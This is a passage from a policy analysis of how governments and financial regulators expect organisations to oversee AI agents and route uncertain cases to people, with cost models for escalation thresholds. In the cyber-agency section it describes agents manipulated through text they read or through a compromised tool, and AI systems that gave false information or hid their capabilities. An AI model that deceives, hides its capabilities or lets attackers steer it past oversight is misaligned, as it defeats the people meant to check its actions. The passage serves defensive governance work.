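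Under AGT.1.2, agencies must maintain oversight through either a human-in-the-loop or a human-on-the-loop model. The details include real-time monitoring, human review at key stages, documented escalation pathways, and processes that let people intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

Letting people intervene is a weaker safeguard than making the agent wait for approval. If the invoice agent tries to pay a suspect account, an employee's power to stop it is useful only if she notices before the money leaves. An agency could describe a stop button as an intervention process even if the agent routinely finishes before anyone could press it. The Digital Transformation Agency gives payments, entitlements and mass notifications as examples of sensitive actions that call for prior approval, and for those actions its advice is close to Canada's. But it uses them to illustrate the in-the-loop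 model and, unlike Canada, gives no general test for other actions.

The same page describes a third model, human-out-of-the-loop, in which people only conduct periodic audits and check samples of completed actions. AGT.1.2 does not list this model among those it permits, so agencies may probably use audits and sample checks in addition to one of the other two models, but not on their own.

An escalation owner alone would probably not satisfy AGT.1.2, because she sees only the cases referred to her. The agency would also need live monitoring, by her or someone else. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's announcement of the addendum, authorised staff can monitor the system in real time, intervene or adjust its actions, and pause or stop it. These are a supervisor's powers, and the announcement does not mention answering questions that the agent cannot settle.

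Criterion AGT.3.6 fits the role best. In it, the Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to provide escalation protocols, human reviews and audit material for each decision point in an agent's workflow. The invoice agent decides whether an invoice matches its order, whether the bank details are sound, and when to pay. A protocol for each decision could send doubts about the order to the purchasing department and doubts about the account to the accounts-payable manager. However, AGT.3.6 is under "Agencies should", while AGT.1.1 and AGT.1.2 are under "Agencies must".

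The addendum covers the three main kinds of boundary case unevenly:

- **Policy conflicts.** Agencies should have rules for contradictory information in an agent's memory, and the Digital Transformation Agency suggests ways to resolve conflicts between agents. Neither helps when a single agent has correctly remembered two company rules that it cannot follow at once.
- **Unusual transactions.** The suggested monitoring looks for unexpected behaviour by the agent. An agent that pays a fraudster's invoice in the usual way is behaving normally, and the unusual thing is the account.
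- **Unexpected states.** The Digital Transformation Agency recommends fallbacks for tools that fail, time out or return something unexpected. A fallback could query the bank again when a payment's status is unclear, but the addendum does not specify when the agent should give up and ask a person.

The Digital Transformation Agency also requires agencies to test agents against unexpected inputs or scenarios. Its suggested measures include task completion, efficiency and compliance with access controls, but not the escalation rate or how well people handle the cases escalated to them.

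### How far "must" reaches in Australia

The addendum extends an existing technical standard. In the introduction to that standard, the Digital Transformation Agency explains that agencies must meet the required criteria to comply and should implement the recommended ones. The notes under each criterion are guidance unless the text specifies otherwise. If the addendum follows the same scheme, as its layout suggests, agencies that want to comply must assign human accountability and maintain oversight, but need not follow AGT.3.6.

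It is less clear whether escalation pathways are required. The notes to AGT.1.1 begin with "This may include", so they are optional. The notes to AGT.1.2 don't begin this way, and the list that contains escalation pathways comes shortly after the statement that oversight "must" exist. Under the general rule, the list is probably still guidance, but an auditor could reasonably object that the agency marked the neighbouring lists as optional but not this one.

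The Digital Transformation Agency is clearer elsewhere in the addendum, where it calls data readiness a "mandatory prerequisite" and tells agencies not to go beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed the quality, governance and security of their data. It could have made a working escalation pathway a condition of deployment in the same way.

The technical standard does not appear to be compulsory, because agencies can record that they have not applied it. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) is mandatory, with some exceptions, for non-corporate Commonwealth entities, broadly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the federal government. Its current version took effect on 15 December 2025. Under the DTA's *Standard for accountability*, which supports the policy, each agency's accountable officials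 are to consider "strongly encouraging" use of the technical standard. Agencies must also keep a register of their AI use cases and record whether they have applied the technical standard fully, partially or not at all.

Agencies still face some pressure to comply. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* states that agencies exploring, developing or using agentic AI "are expected to apply" it together with the main standard. Agencies must share their registers with the DTA every six months, so the DTA can see which of them have not complied. Because the required criteria draw on existing laws and policies, an agency that ignores a criterion may also be breaking a rule that does bind it.

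The binding policy requires a named person, the accountable use case owner, for every AI use case within its scope. The register must contain the owner's name and email address. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's rules, the owner must assess the impact of the use case, monitor it regularly and repeat the assessment when necessary. Agencies may split the accountability between roles, such as a business area and a technology area, and owners may delegate their tasks. No rule requires the owner to be available when an agent refers a case outside working hours.

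The Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard covers AI products for administrative decision-making but excludes "automated decision-making", and its introduction gives no way to distinguish the two. It is therefore unclear whether the standard covers an agent that approves routine permits and refers the rest, though agencies may choose to apply it to excluded systems. In Canada, by contrast, such an agent would come under the government's strictest rules.

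### New South Wales: one owner per agent

Australia's federal policy does not cover state governments. New South Wales published its own guidance in October 2025, about seven months before Canada's. Digital NSW states that the guidance is not mandatory, but it contains several practical details that the two national texts lack.

Each agent should have one Accountable Owner, from the business side if the agent automates business or customer-facing processes and from IT if it automates systems or infrastructure. An agent that does both should have a primary owner, usually from the business side, and a secondary one, usually from IT. A system owner oversees any workflow with several agents. Naming a primary owner avoids some confusion but does not settle who decides a particular case. For example, if the ledger shows an invoice as paid and the bank does not, the finance manager and the IT manager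 could each think the other is dealing with it.

Digital NSW gives agencies more freedom than Canada does to use referral by exception. Its comparison of technologies lists approval checkpoints as optional for an autonomous agent and has the owner monitor anomalies. The owner must still define what the agent may do, what needs human approval and what only humans may do, and must prevent the agent from changing those limits. An agency could therefore let the invoice agent pay established accounts by itself, require approval for new ones, and let only staff change bank details.

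The guidance also suggests that agencies set service levels for escalation, which are targets for how quickly somebody responds. It gives no figures, but the target would presumably be shorter for a suspected fraud than for a disputed discount. Before an agent goes into production, the agency should train the agent's owner and support staff on the escalation paths and test whether people can take over the work by hand.

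Finally, Digital NSW recommends a default limit of three to five agents per owner, unless someone approves an exemption. This is the only numerical limit on an owner's responsibilities in the three texts, but it counts agents, and the workload depends on how many cases those agents refer. Five agents as busy as the invoice agent could refer 100 cases a day, too many for one person to review properly, while five agents that rarely refer cases might leave their owner with almost nothing to do. A limit on expected cases per day would be more useful for an owner who is also the escalation owner.

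### The three texts compared

| | Government of Canada | Digital Transformation Agency | Digital NSW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Guidance without penalties; a separate directive binds for administrative decisions | "Must" and "should" criteria in a standard that a binding policy only encourages | Not mandatory |
| Who answers for the agent | A named role and a designated human owner | A human, plus an accountable use case owner under the binding policy | One Accountable Owner, with additional owners for agents that span functions |
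| Who receives a referred case | The department states who | The agency documents a pathway | Escalation contacts |
| Absence or departure of the owner | A delegate; the department pauses, reassigns or deactivates the agent | The use case owner may delegate; no rule on pausing the agent | A process for changing the owner |
| Actions that wait for a person | Changes of state, unless impact is low and reversal trivial | Sensitive actions, as examples; on-the-loop oversight also acceptable | The owner decides; checkpoints optional |
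| Means of stopping the agent | A mechanism outside the agent | Kill switches linked to operational controls | Shutdown paths and manual takeover |
| Escalation rate | Departments review it | No mention | No mention |
| Time limit for answering a case | None | None | The agency sets a service level; no figure |
| Limit on one person's workload | A plan for resources and fatigue; no figure | None | Three to five agents by default; no limit on cases |
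| Competence of whoever decides the case | General training and maintained skills | General understanding of when and how to intervene | Training on risk controls, escalation paths and troubleshooting |
| Authority to decide the case | No rule | No rule | No rule |

### What agencies have to settle for themselves

The missing time limits are understandable, since no single limit would suit both a fraud alert and a borderline permit application. But an agency has to set a limit for each kind of case and decide what happens when it expires. The Government of Canada recommends "immediate" review of ambiguous files without defining the word, so if such a file arrives at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a department could take it to mean that evening or Monday morning.

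The rules on competence mostly cover knowledge of the AI system. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, part of the main technical standard, requires agencies to ensure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene. Canada's directive requires training courses for staff at Level III, and recurring courses with proof of completion at Level IV. An employee could meet all these requirements and know how to pause the invoice agent, but still be unable to tell whether a supplier has really changed banks. The agency would have to add a requirement that an escalation owner understand the subject matter of the cases.

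The most serious omission is the recipient's authority, because agencies can satisfy the other requirements on paper without it. Both countries could fix this by adding a line to their templates that states which decisions the recipient may make alone. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, which both countries signed, focuses on security.

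Australia's registers of AI use cases could eventually show how widely agencies apply the technical standard. They will show less about escalation, because the minimum fields include the accountable owner's email address but no escalation contact, and because agencies only have to share the registers with the DTA, not publish them.

In August, RIMPA (2026), a professional body for records managers, said it expects its members in the Australian public sector to shift from performing each task to overseeing agents that retrieve records, apply retention rules and initiate workflows such as disposal. Human-on-the-loop oversight is difficult for disposal. If an agent misapplies a retention rule and destroys a file that a citizen has requested under freedom-of-information law, a supervisor who notices the error in the log an hour later can stop the next deletion but may not be able to recover the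 file. An agency would do better to make the agent hold any record subject to an open request and refer it to someone who can decide whether to keep it.

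## What other governments and financial regulators ask

Other governments and financial regulators mostly ask for a person's approval before an agent takes listed actions. Fewer provide for an agent that does routine work alone and refers exceptions to a person. The clearest example is a framework for financial agents from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator.

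The texts on agents from Singapore, five countries' cyber agencies, and the Canadian and British financial regulators create no legal duties of their own. The EU AI Act does create legal duties, and it is the only one of these texts that requires the person overseeing a system to have authority. However, its duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 and would probably not cover an agent that pays suppliers.

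### Cyber agencies: approval where errors are costly

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate published the Australian edition as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so they would presumably advise against letting an agent send €18,400 to a new bank account.

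They recommend human approval before any high-impact action, and review or approval wherever an error would have serious consequences. Their examples are resetting a system, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs, a person should review and approve the request before the agent proceeds.

One of the agencies' hypothetical cases shows why agents need a fixed rule about logs. A company gives an agent broad write access to its computers to install software patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Nothing in the example suggests that the agent was in doubt, so an instruction to escalate when uncertain would probably not have helped.

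The agencies therefore want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They warn that attackers can manipulate agents through text they read, and that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities. An agent under an attacker's control would be a poor judge of when to call a person.

But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend that agents stop by default and escalate to human reviewers in uncertain situations. The two recommendations are compatible if an agent can add to the list of cases that need human approval but never remove any. At the invoice company, software would hold every payment to a recently changed account, regardless of the agent's assessment. The agent could also refer an invoice to a reviewer because a note on it mentioned a settled dispute.

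The agencies treat unclear accountability as a separate risk. In their example, several agents approve payments or update records together, and the outcome is wrong. Each agent handled a small part of the work and the logs are fragmented, so it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

This would also make an escalation owner's job harder. Suppose one agent reads the invoice, another looks up the supplier's account and a third instructs the bank. If the account number looks wrong, the first agent may have misread it, the second may have found an old record, or a fraudster may have changed the record. The owner can't tell which without a log that covers all three agents. The agencies recommend such a log and also want agents to show where the key parts of their answers came from.

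They also recommend that organisations clearly assign responsibility for errors and define legal accountability in their policies. They say much less about the person who receives a case, who is called a "human reviewer" and has no stated deadline, stand-in or power to decide. All of this is advice, and the document carries a disclaimer that it should not be treated as legal advice.

### Singapore: which actions wait, and whether approval works

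Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecommunications, published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May. The digital ministry (MDDI)'s launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes the framework as guidance for organisations that deploy agents.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests four kinds of action that could require human approval:

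- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- outlier behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that users choose for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The outlier category is closest to referral by exception, because the agent proceeds until it does something atypical. Someone still has to decide what to measure. For example, a rule based on a supplier's median amount would miss the payment to the changed bank account.

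If the company took IMDA's example of irreversible actions literally, every payment would wait for human approval, as under the Canadian guide, and the outlier category would be redundant. But elsewhere in the framework, IMDA describes agents that need approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. It also accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale.

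One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can divide the work. Dayos has an agent that handles support tickets in three tiers:

- About 60% of tickets are minor and reversible, such as password resets. The agent proposes an action, the user confirms it, and a designated reviewer audits a sample biweekly.
- About 30% are moderately serious, such as failed connections between systems. The agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix.
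- The remaining 10% include security changes and production deployments, which the agent does not touch.

Here the type of ticket determines whether an engineer is involved. This rule is predictable and easy to audit, but an unusual case in the lowest tier could go through without an engineer seeing it. If an impostor requests a password reset, the impostor may also be the one who confirms the agent's proposal. Dayos considers every action in this tier reversible, but resetting the password again would not recover any data the impostor had already copied. The company would need a separate trigger for suspicious requests, and someone to receive them.

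IMDA goes further on competence than the Canadian and Australian guidance. It asks organisations to ensure that reviewers have the domain expertise to evaluate an agent's actions, and gives the example of users who let an agent write software but cannot judge the code.

In the January version of the framework, IMDA advised organisations to regularly audit whether human oversight was still working, but did not explain how. Version 1.5 suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low override rate or a very short response time may mean that people are approving actions without reviewing them. IMDA also suggests looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

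These figures mean different things for different roles. An approver who sees all 2,000 invoices should rarely object, because nearly all of them are fine. An escalation owner sees only the 20 that looked wrong, so a low override rate is more surprising. She may be approving cases without reading them, or the agent may be referring too many harmless ones. The company could find out which by having someone else investigate a sample of the cases she approved.

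Response times also depend on the case. Thirty seconds may be enough to recognise a duplicate invoice, but it is too short for a call to a supplier about a changed account. An average over all cases would hide this difference, so a company should compare response times within each type of case.

Version 1.5 also covers what happens when nobody answers an escalation, which the Canadian and Australian guidance does not. IMDA recommends denying an action by default if human supervisors are unreachable, or if the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. This is the right fallback for the suspect bank account, provided that the case stays in the owner's queue. If the software closed the case as denied, an honest supplier could go unpaid until it complained.

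IMDA does not assign anyone in particular to decide referred cases. In its example of how to divide responsibilities, senior leaders set the escalation process, product teams build and monitor the agent, and cybersecurity teams protect it. A case study from the accounting firm PwC comes closer to assigning that role. In it, a "use case owner" is accountable for an agent system that drafts reports, and subject specialists review and approve the drafts. But the specialists are approvers rather than escalation owners, because they review every draft instead of only referred cases.

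### Four outcomes for a financial agent

Unusual transactions are the central problem for agents in finance, and banks dealt with them long before agents existed. On 3 July 2026, MAS published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework it developed with financial institutions and technology companies. SAFR applies to agents that act on their own. According to Fintech News Singapore, such agents might initiate payments, submit trading orders, approve credit applications, file regulatory reports or settle insurance claims.

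SAFR checks an agent's decisions before they are executed. As Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains, the software first confirms that the agent is in the institution's register. It then compares the proposed action with a rulebook that can include company policies, regulations, product rules and customer instructions. A "disposition engine" chooses one of four outcomes, and a log that nobody can secretly alter records the decision.

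The invoice company could use the four outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | What happens | Possible use at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | A matching invoice, paid to an account the supplier has used for years |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, but the software flags it for monitoring | An invoice slightly larger than usual, paid to the same account |
| Escalate | The action waits for human review | A payment to an account that changed yesterday |
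| Deny | The action does not go ahead | A payment to a supplier the company has banned |

Of these texts, SAFR best fits the role of an escalation owner. Routine payments go ahead, a person reviews only the escalated ones, and the software can hold a payment even if the agent doesn't recognise a problem. The company should use "observe" only for payments it could afford to lose.

Like any outside rule, the engine catches only the problems somebody foresaw. If the rulebook has nothing about recently changed accounts, the payment to the fraudster goes through automatically, and the log shows that it passed every check. The conflict between the discount and the dispute would also need its own rule.

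Institutions can connect SAFR to an agent in two ways. The agent can record each action before taking it, or a gateway can intercept the agent's calls to outside systems. The record would show the escalation owner what the agent intended and why, but only if the agent produces it. A gateway can be added to an existing agent and doesn't rely on the agent to report its actions, though it may capture less about the agent's reasons. A bank with the resources could use both and investigate any mismatch between the agent's records and the intercepted calls.

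Bernama's *Singapore Unveils Safeguards Framework For AI Agents In Finance* reports that MAS introduced the framework because agents increasingly act faster than people can practically oversee. When execution is automatic, a badly written rule can let through many bad payments before anyone notices.

SAFR has no legal force. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is not regulatory guidance or a statement of supervisors' expectations, and it doesn't anticipate future rules. Companies including Mastercard, Visa and OCBC have contributed use cases, which suggest that the design is practical but don't establish that the right transactions reach a person.

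Another of IMDA's case studies shows the difference between denying an action and escalating it. The Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises a maximum total, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks any action outside the limits and logs it. This protects the company from a large theft, but a legitimate bonus could push the total over the maximum. Someone would then have to find out why the payroll had stopped and decide whether to raise the maximum.

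### Financial supervisors in Canada and the UK

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, published the bulletin *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026. It mentions escalation triggers and ownership, but neither term refers to an escalation owner in the sense used here.

OSFI recommends "clear escalation triggers" as part of aligning an institution's AI strategy with its risk appetite (the amount of risk it is willing to accept). Such a trigger might alert senior management when an agent misdirects more than ten payments in a week, but it would not cover what an employee should do with one suspect payment. OSFI also wants institutions to define ownership across the AI lifecycle, which settles who is responsible for a system but leaves open who answers its questions day to day.

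OSFI suggests approval checkpoints for individual actions when the risk or impact is high. It also suggests human oversight of material decisions, with records that show how the AI's output contributed to them. Each agent should have its own identity, because shared credentials undermine accountability. If three agents shared one login, an escalation owner might have to stop all of them to stop the one that was paying the wrong account.

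The bulletin lists measures that institutions "can consider", but OSFI links most of them to existing guidelines on technology risk, operational resilience and outside suppliers, which contain supervisory expectations. A Canadian bank therefore has more reason to follow the bulletin than a Singaporean bank has to follow SAFR, though neither text requires approval checkpoints.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026, based partly on its supervision of firms. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, those firms had no clear route for escalating issues or challenging decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. The phrase "some firms" does not indicate how common these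 problems are.

The FCA wants clear escalation routes, trained oversight staff and human oversight that is more than a formality. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) also lists escalation triggers and senior managers who are personally accountable for AI systems. In one of the FCA's good examples, a firm keeps a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable, and its chatbot uses the list to flag people who may need a human adviser. Only flagged customers are referred, and the firm can update the list as it learns.

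Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the FCA will ask firms who oversees their AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for them. Those could be two people, much like an escalation owner and an accountable owner. But a person with day-to-day oversight might only watch a dashboard, so a firm would still have to give her the power to decide cases.

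The FCA's examples add no new rules to those that firms already have to follow. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) quotes the FCA's description of them as "illustrative, non-exhaustive", and notes that they are relevant to agentic AI as well as older kinds. The FCA would not act against a firm just for ignoring the examples, but it might if customers suffered because the firm had no escalation route.

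Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA also intends its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near-misses. Firms will have to decide what counts as a near-miss. It looks like a near-miss if the agent sends a fraudulent payment and the bank happens to reject it, but not if the agent refers the payment and the escalation owner stops it, because then the safeguard has worked. A log of referred cases would not contain the payment that the agent sent.

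Separate FCA guidance covers customers who use their own agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms should consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and how to establish what the customer has allowed the agent to do. If a customer's agent suddenly orders a transfer to an unfamiliar account, the bank's escalation owner could not settle the case alone. Contacting the agent would not be enough, and the bank may need to ask the customer.

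### The EU AI Act: authority, but no duty to refer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly covers how companies design high-risk systems. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the people overseeing it must have competence, training, authority and support.

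The guidance on agents does not require overseers to have the necessary authority. Suppose a bank assigns oversight of a loan system to an employee who can reverse a refusal only with her manager's permission. The bank could hardly claim that she has the necessary authority. A department could make the same arrangement without breaching the Canadian or Australian guidance.

Neither article requires systems to refer difficult cases to a person or to get approval for actions in general. The Act requires approval only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a list of suspects. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

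A bank could therefore use an agent that approves routine personal loans and refers unusual ones to an officer. But assessing individuals' creditworthiness is generally a high-risk use under the Act, and Article 14 covers oversight of the whole system, not only the referred cases. Somebody would also have to monitor the loans the agent decided alone and be able to reverse a bad decision.

Paying supplier invoices is not among the Act's high-risk uses, so the invoice company would probably have no duties under either article. The Act classifies systems mainly by their effects on people's safety and rights, and a company's loss of €18,400 to a fraudster is not that kind of harm.

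### Approval lists and exceptions

| Text | Who receives the case | Which actions | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Human reviewers | High-impact actions, costly errors, uncertain situations | Recommendations |
| IMDA | People with domain expertise | High-stakes, irreversible, outlier and user-defined actions | Voluntary guidance |
| MAS (SAFR) | A human reviewer | Any action that the institution's rules escalate | None; an industry model |
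| OSFI | No specific recipient | High-risk and high-impact actions | Measures to consider, linked to existing guidelines |
| FCA | Whoever the firm's escalation route names | Cases that meet the firm's triggers | Examples of how to meet existing rules |
| EU AI Act | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | No general list; two people confirm biometric matches | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 |

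The cyber agencies favour approval lists because they worry about attackers. In another of their hypothetical cases, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. An approver would have seen these payments, though she might have approved them too, whereas an escalation owner would never have heard of them.

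SAFR is a response to volume and speed, and IMDA adds that people who handle too many alerts become tired and start trusting the system too much. An approval list that is too long can therefore make each approval less reliable. One compromise is that of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which can read files freely but needs permission to edit them or run commands. Permission for a command can be permanent within a project, but the agent asks again if a later command of the same kind looks suspicious.

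The two approaches overlap when a list describes circumstances as well as actions. For example, "payments to accounts less than thirty days old" is both an entry on an approval list and an exception to the rule that the agent pays invoices by itself. Who or what recognises the case matters more than this distinction, because fixed rules and agents miss different problems.

Companies can often shorten the list by moving the approval to an earlier step. If suppliers change their bank details 15 times a day and each change takes ten minutes to check, approving the changes takes two and a half hours a day, compared with 67 hours for approving every payment. The invoice company could require a person to confirm every change of account, let the agent pay confirmed accounts, and have it refer anything else that looks wrong to a person. An attacker would then have to deceive both the agent and the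 person who calls the supplier.

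## The theory of when an agent should escalate

Governments advise organisations to have agents refer uncertain cases to a person, but they don't specify how uncertain an agent has to be. Decision theory offers a way to set this threshold. Its basic rule compares the burden of asking a person with the expected harm of acting without asking. The rule works well for a single invoice but less well when an owner has fifty cases in her queue, and for some cases it is the wrong rule.

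### The cost rule

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the escalation threshold from two costs. An agent makes a yes-or-no decision on a person's behalf, such as whether to pay an invoice, and has a probability p of being right. If it escalates, the company pays c_l for the person's time. If it acts, the company pays nothing when the agent is right and a larger cost, c_w, when it is wrong.

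Escalating therefore costs c_l every time. Acting costs c_w only when the agent is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the average cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_w. The agent should escalate when that is the more expensive option:

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives the threshold:

p < 1 − c_l / c_w

Suppose a review at the invoice company costs $15 (ten minutes at $90 an hour) and a wrong payment costs $600. The agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − 15/600, or 97.5%. At 96%, paying the invoice has an expected loss of $24, which is more than the cost of a review, so the agent should escalate. At 99%, the expected loss is $6 and the agent should pay.

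The threshold for acting without review depends only on the ratio of the cost of a mistake to the cost of a review. Here a mistake costs 40 times as much as a review, so the agent should act alone only if it is more than 97.5% likely to be right. An agent that is right 19 times out of 20 falls short of that. If a mistake cost only four times as much as a review, the threshold would be 75%.

A single threshold for all invoices would be crude, because the cost of a mistake depends on the amount of the invoice. If the company would lose the whole payment, the threshold is 62.5% for a $40 invoice and 99.925% for a $20,000 one. An invoice for less than $15 is never worth reviewing on cost alone, although a fraudster who worked this out could send many of them.

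The cost of a review is also easy to underestimate. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that one group of customer chats that an agent passed to a human worker lasted 40.8% longer than comparable chats that humans handled throughout. If the same were true of invoices, a review estimated at $15 would cost about $21, and the threshold would drop to 96.5%.

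The rule assumes that the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops this assumption for the case where a weaker AI model hands difficult work to a stronger one. If the recipient is right with probability q, escalating costs c_l plus (1 − q) × c_w, and the threshold becomes q − c_l / c_w. The same arithmetic applies to a human recipient. If the owner decides 98% of cases correctly, the invoice agent's threshold falls from 97.5% to 95.5%. If the owner decides 90% correctly, it falls to 87.5%. Weighing a system's reliability against an expert's is the central idea of learning to defer, a field that began with *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017). *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave the field a firmer mathematical basis.

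### When the agent's confidence is wrong

The agent has to estimate p, and the threshold is correct only if that estimate is calibrated, meaning that the agent is right on about 96% of the invoices to which it assigns 96%.

Suppose the estimate is always too high by an amount μ. The agent compares p + μ with the threshold, so it escalates only when p is below the threshold minus μ. With an overestimate of two points, the invoice agent's effective threshold is 95.5%. The agent rates the 96% invoice at 98% and pays it, so the company bears an expected loss of $24 when escalating would have cost $15.

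Underconfidence raises the effective threshold. An agent that underestimates its accuracy by two percentage points escalates every invoice it has less than a 99.5% chance of getting right. At three points the effective threshold passes 100%, and the agent refers all 2,000 invoices, including those it is certain to get right, which would take 333 hours of review a day. When mistakes are expensive, the agent may act only within a narrow band at the top of the scale, here 2.5 points wide, so slight underconfidence can make it escalate everything.

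DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. For a single invoice, though, a needless review wastes at most $15, while a payment the agent should have referred can lose nearly $600.

A company could correct a constant bias by moving the threshold, for example from 97.5% to 99.5% for the agent that overestimates by two points. But an agent may judge discounts accurately and be far too confident about bank accounts, and then no single adjustment corrects both. More generally, Shaikh proves that at the threshold where acting and escalating cost the same, the average excess cost per decision is at most the cost of a mistake times the average error in the estimated probability. An average error of two points could therefore cost the invoice company up to $12 an invoice. The actual figure would usually be much lower, because an error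 is harmless unless it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

The worst errors come from failures that look like successes. In a simulation of 40,000 queries, Shaikh gave some failing cases the same signals as successful ones. As the share of these cases rose from zero to 30% of failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A fraudulent invoice is one such case, because the fraudster designs it to look ordinary.

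### The owner's time

The cost rule charges $15 for every referral, however many there are. An owner has about eight hours a day.

Suppose an agent processes 2,000 invoices a day and 10 of them need a person. The agent catches nine of the 10 (90%) and wrongly flags about 40 of the other 1,990 (2%). The owner therefore receives about 49 cases, only nine of which need her, and at ten minutes each they fill her whole day.

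| | False alarms | Real cases referred | Total | Share that are real | Owner's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of routine invoices flagged | 40 | 9 | 49 | 18% | 8 h 10 min |
| 1% of routine invoices flagged | 20 | 9 | 29 | 31% | 4 h 50 min |
| 2% flagged, every real case caught | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% | 8 h 20 min |

Halving the false alarms saves the owner three hours and twenty minutes and raises the share of escalated cases that are real from under one in five to nearly one in three. Catching the tenth real case adds only ten minutes. False alarms take up most of her day because routine invoices outnumber the others by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces a lot of work.

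If the company halves unnecessary referrals by giving the agent better information, such as the bank's live payment status, it saves on reviews without missing more real cases. If it only raises the agent's threshold for referring a case, the agent will miss more real cases too. Twenty fewer reviews a day save $300 and each additional wrong payment costs $600, so the company loses money if the share of real cases caught falls from 90% to below about 85%.

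The cost rule by itself would allow far more false alarms than this. At a threshold of 97.5%, the agent refers any invoice with more than a 1-in-40 chance of being a mistake, so the rule allows up to 39 needless reviews for each mistake avoided. With ten problem invoices a day, a perfectly calibrated agent could refer as many as 400 invoices, which would take 67 hours to review, and still follow the rule.

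Once the owner's day is full, the cost of an extra referral rises from $15 to the expected loss from the case it displaces. If that is an average case from her queue, with an 18% chance of being a $600 mistake, the cost is about $110 and the threshold falls to about 82%. The agent should then send her only cases that are riskier than the ones they displace. But if the company can hire a second reviewer at $15 a case, the original threshold of 97.5% is still right, and the shortage is a staffing mistake that lowering the threshold would hide.

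*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a queue of questions shared by several agents that work for one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers each carry a penalty.

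In this model, an agent's uncertainty does not by itself determine the best time to ask. Asking early can pay off if the agent has other tasks, because the answer can arrive in the meantime. No policy that treats each task separately is optimal, because every question delays the others. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that the odds of a search succeeding are known, though a real company would have to estimate those odds.

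The model also shows why an agent shouldn't search forever. Suppose there is a 60% chance that some email records whether the supplier's dispute is over, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the email if it exists. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails, the third has a 14% chance, because each failure makes it less likely that the email exists. If the discount expires tonight, the agent should ask the owner now and keep searching. If it finds the email before she gets to the question, it should withdraw the question.

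### A reviewer who tires

These calculations assume that the owner judges her forty-ninth case as well as her first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who judges later cases less well, and finds that sending more cases to a person can make a system less safe.

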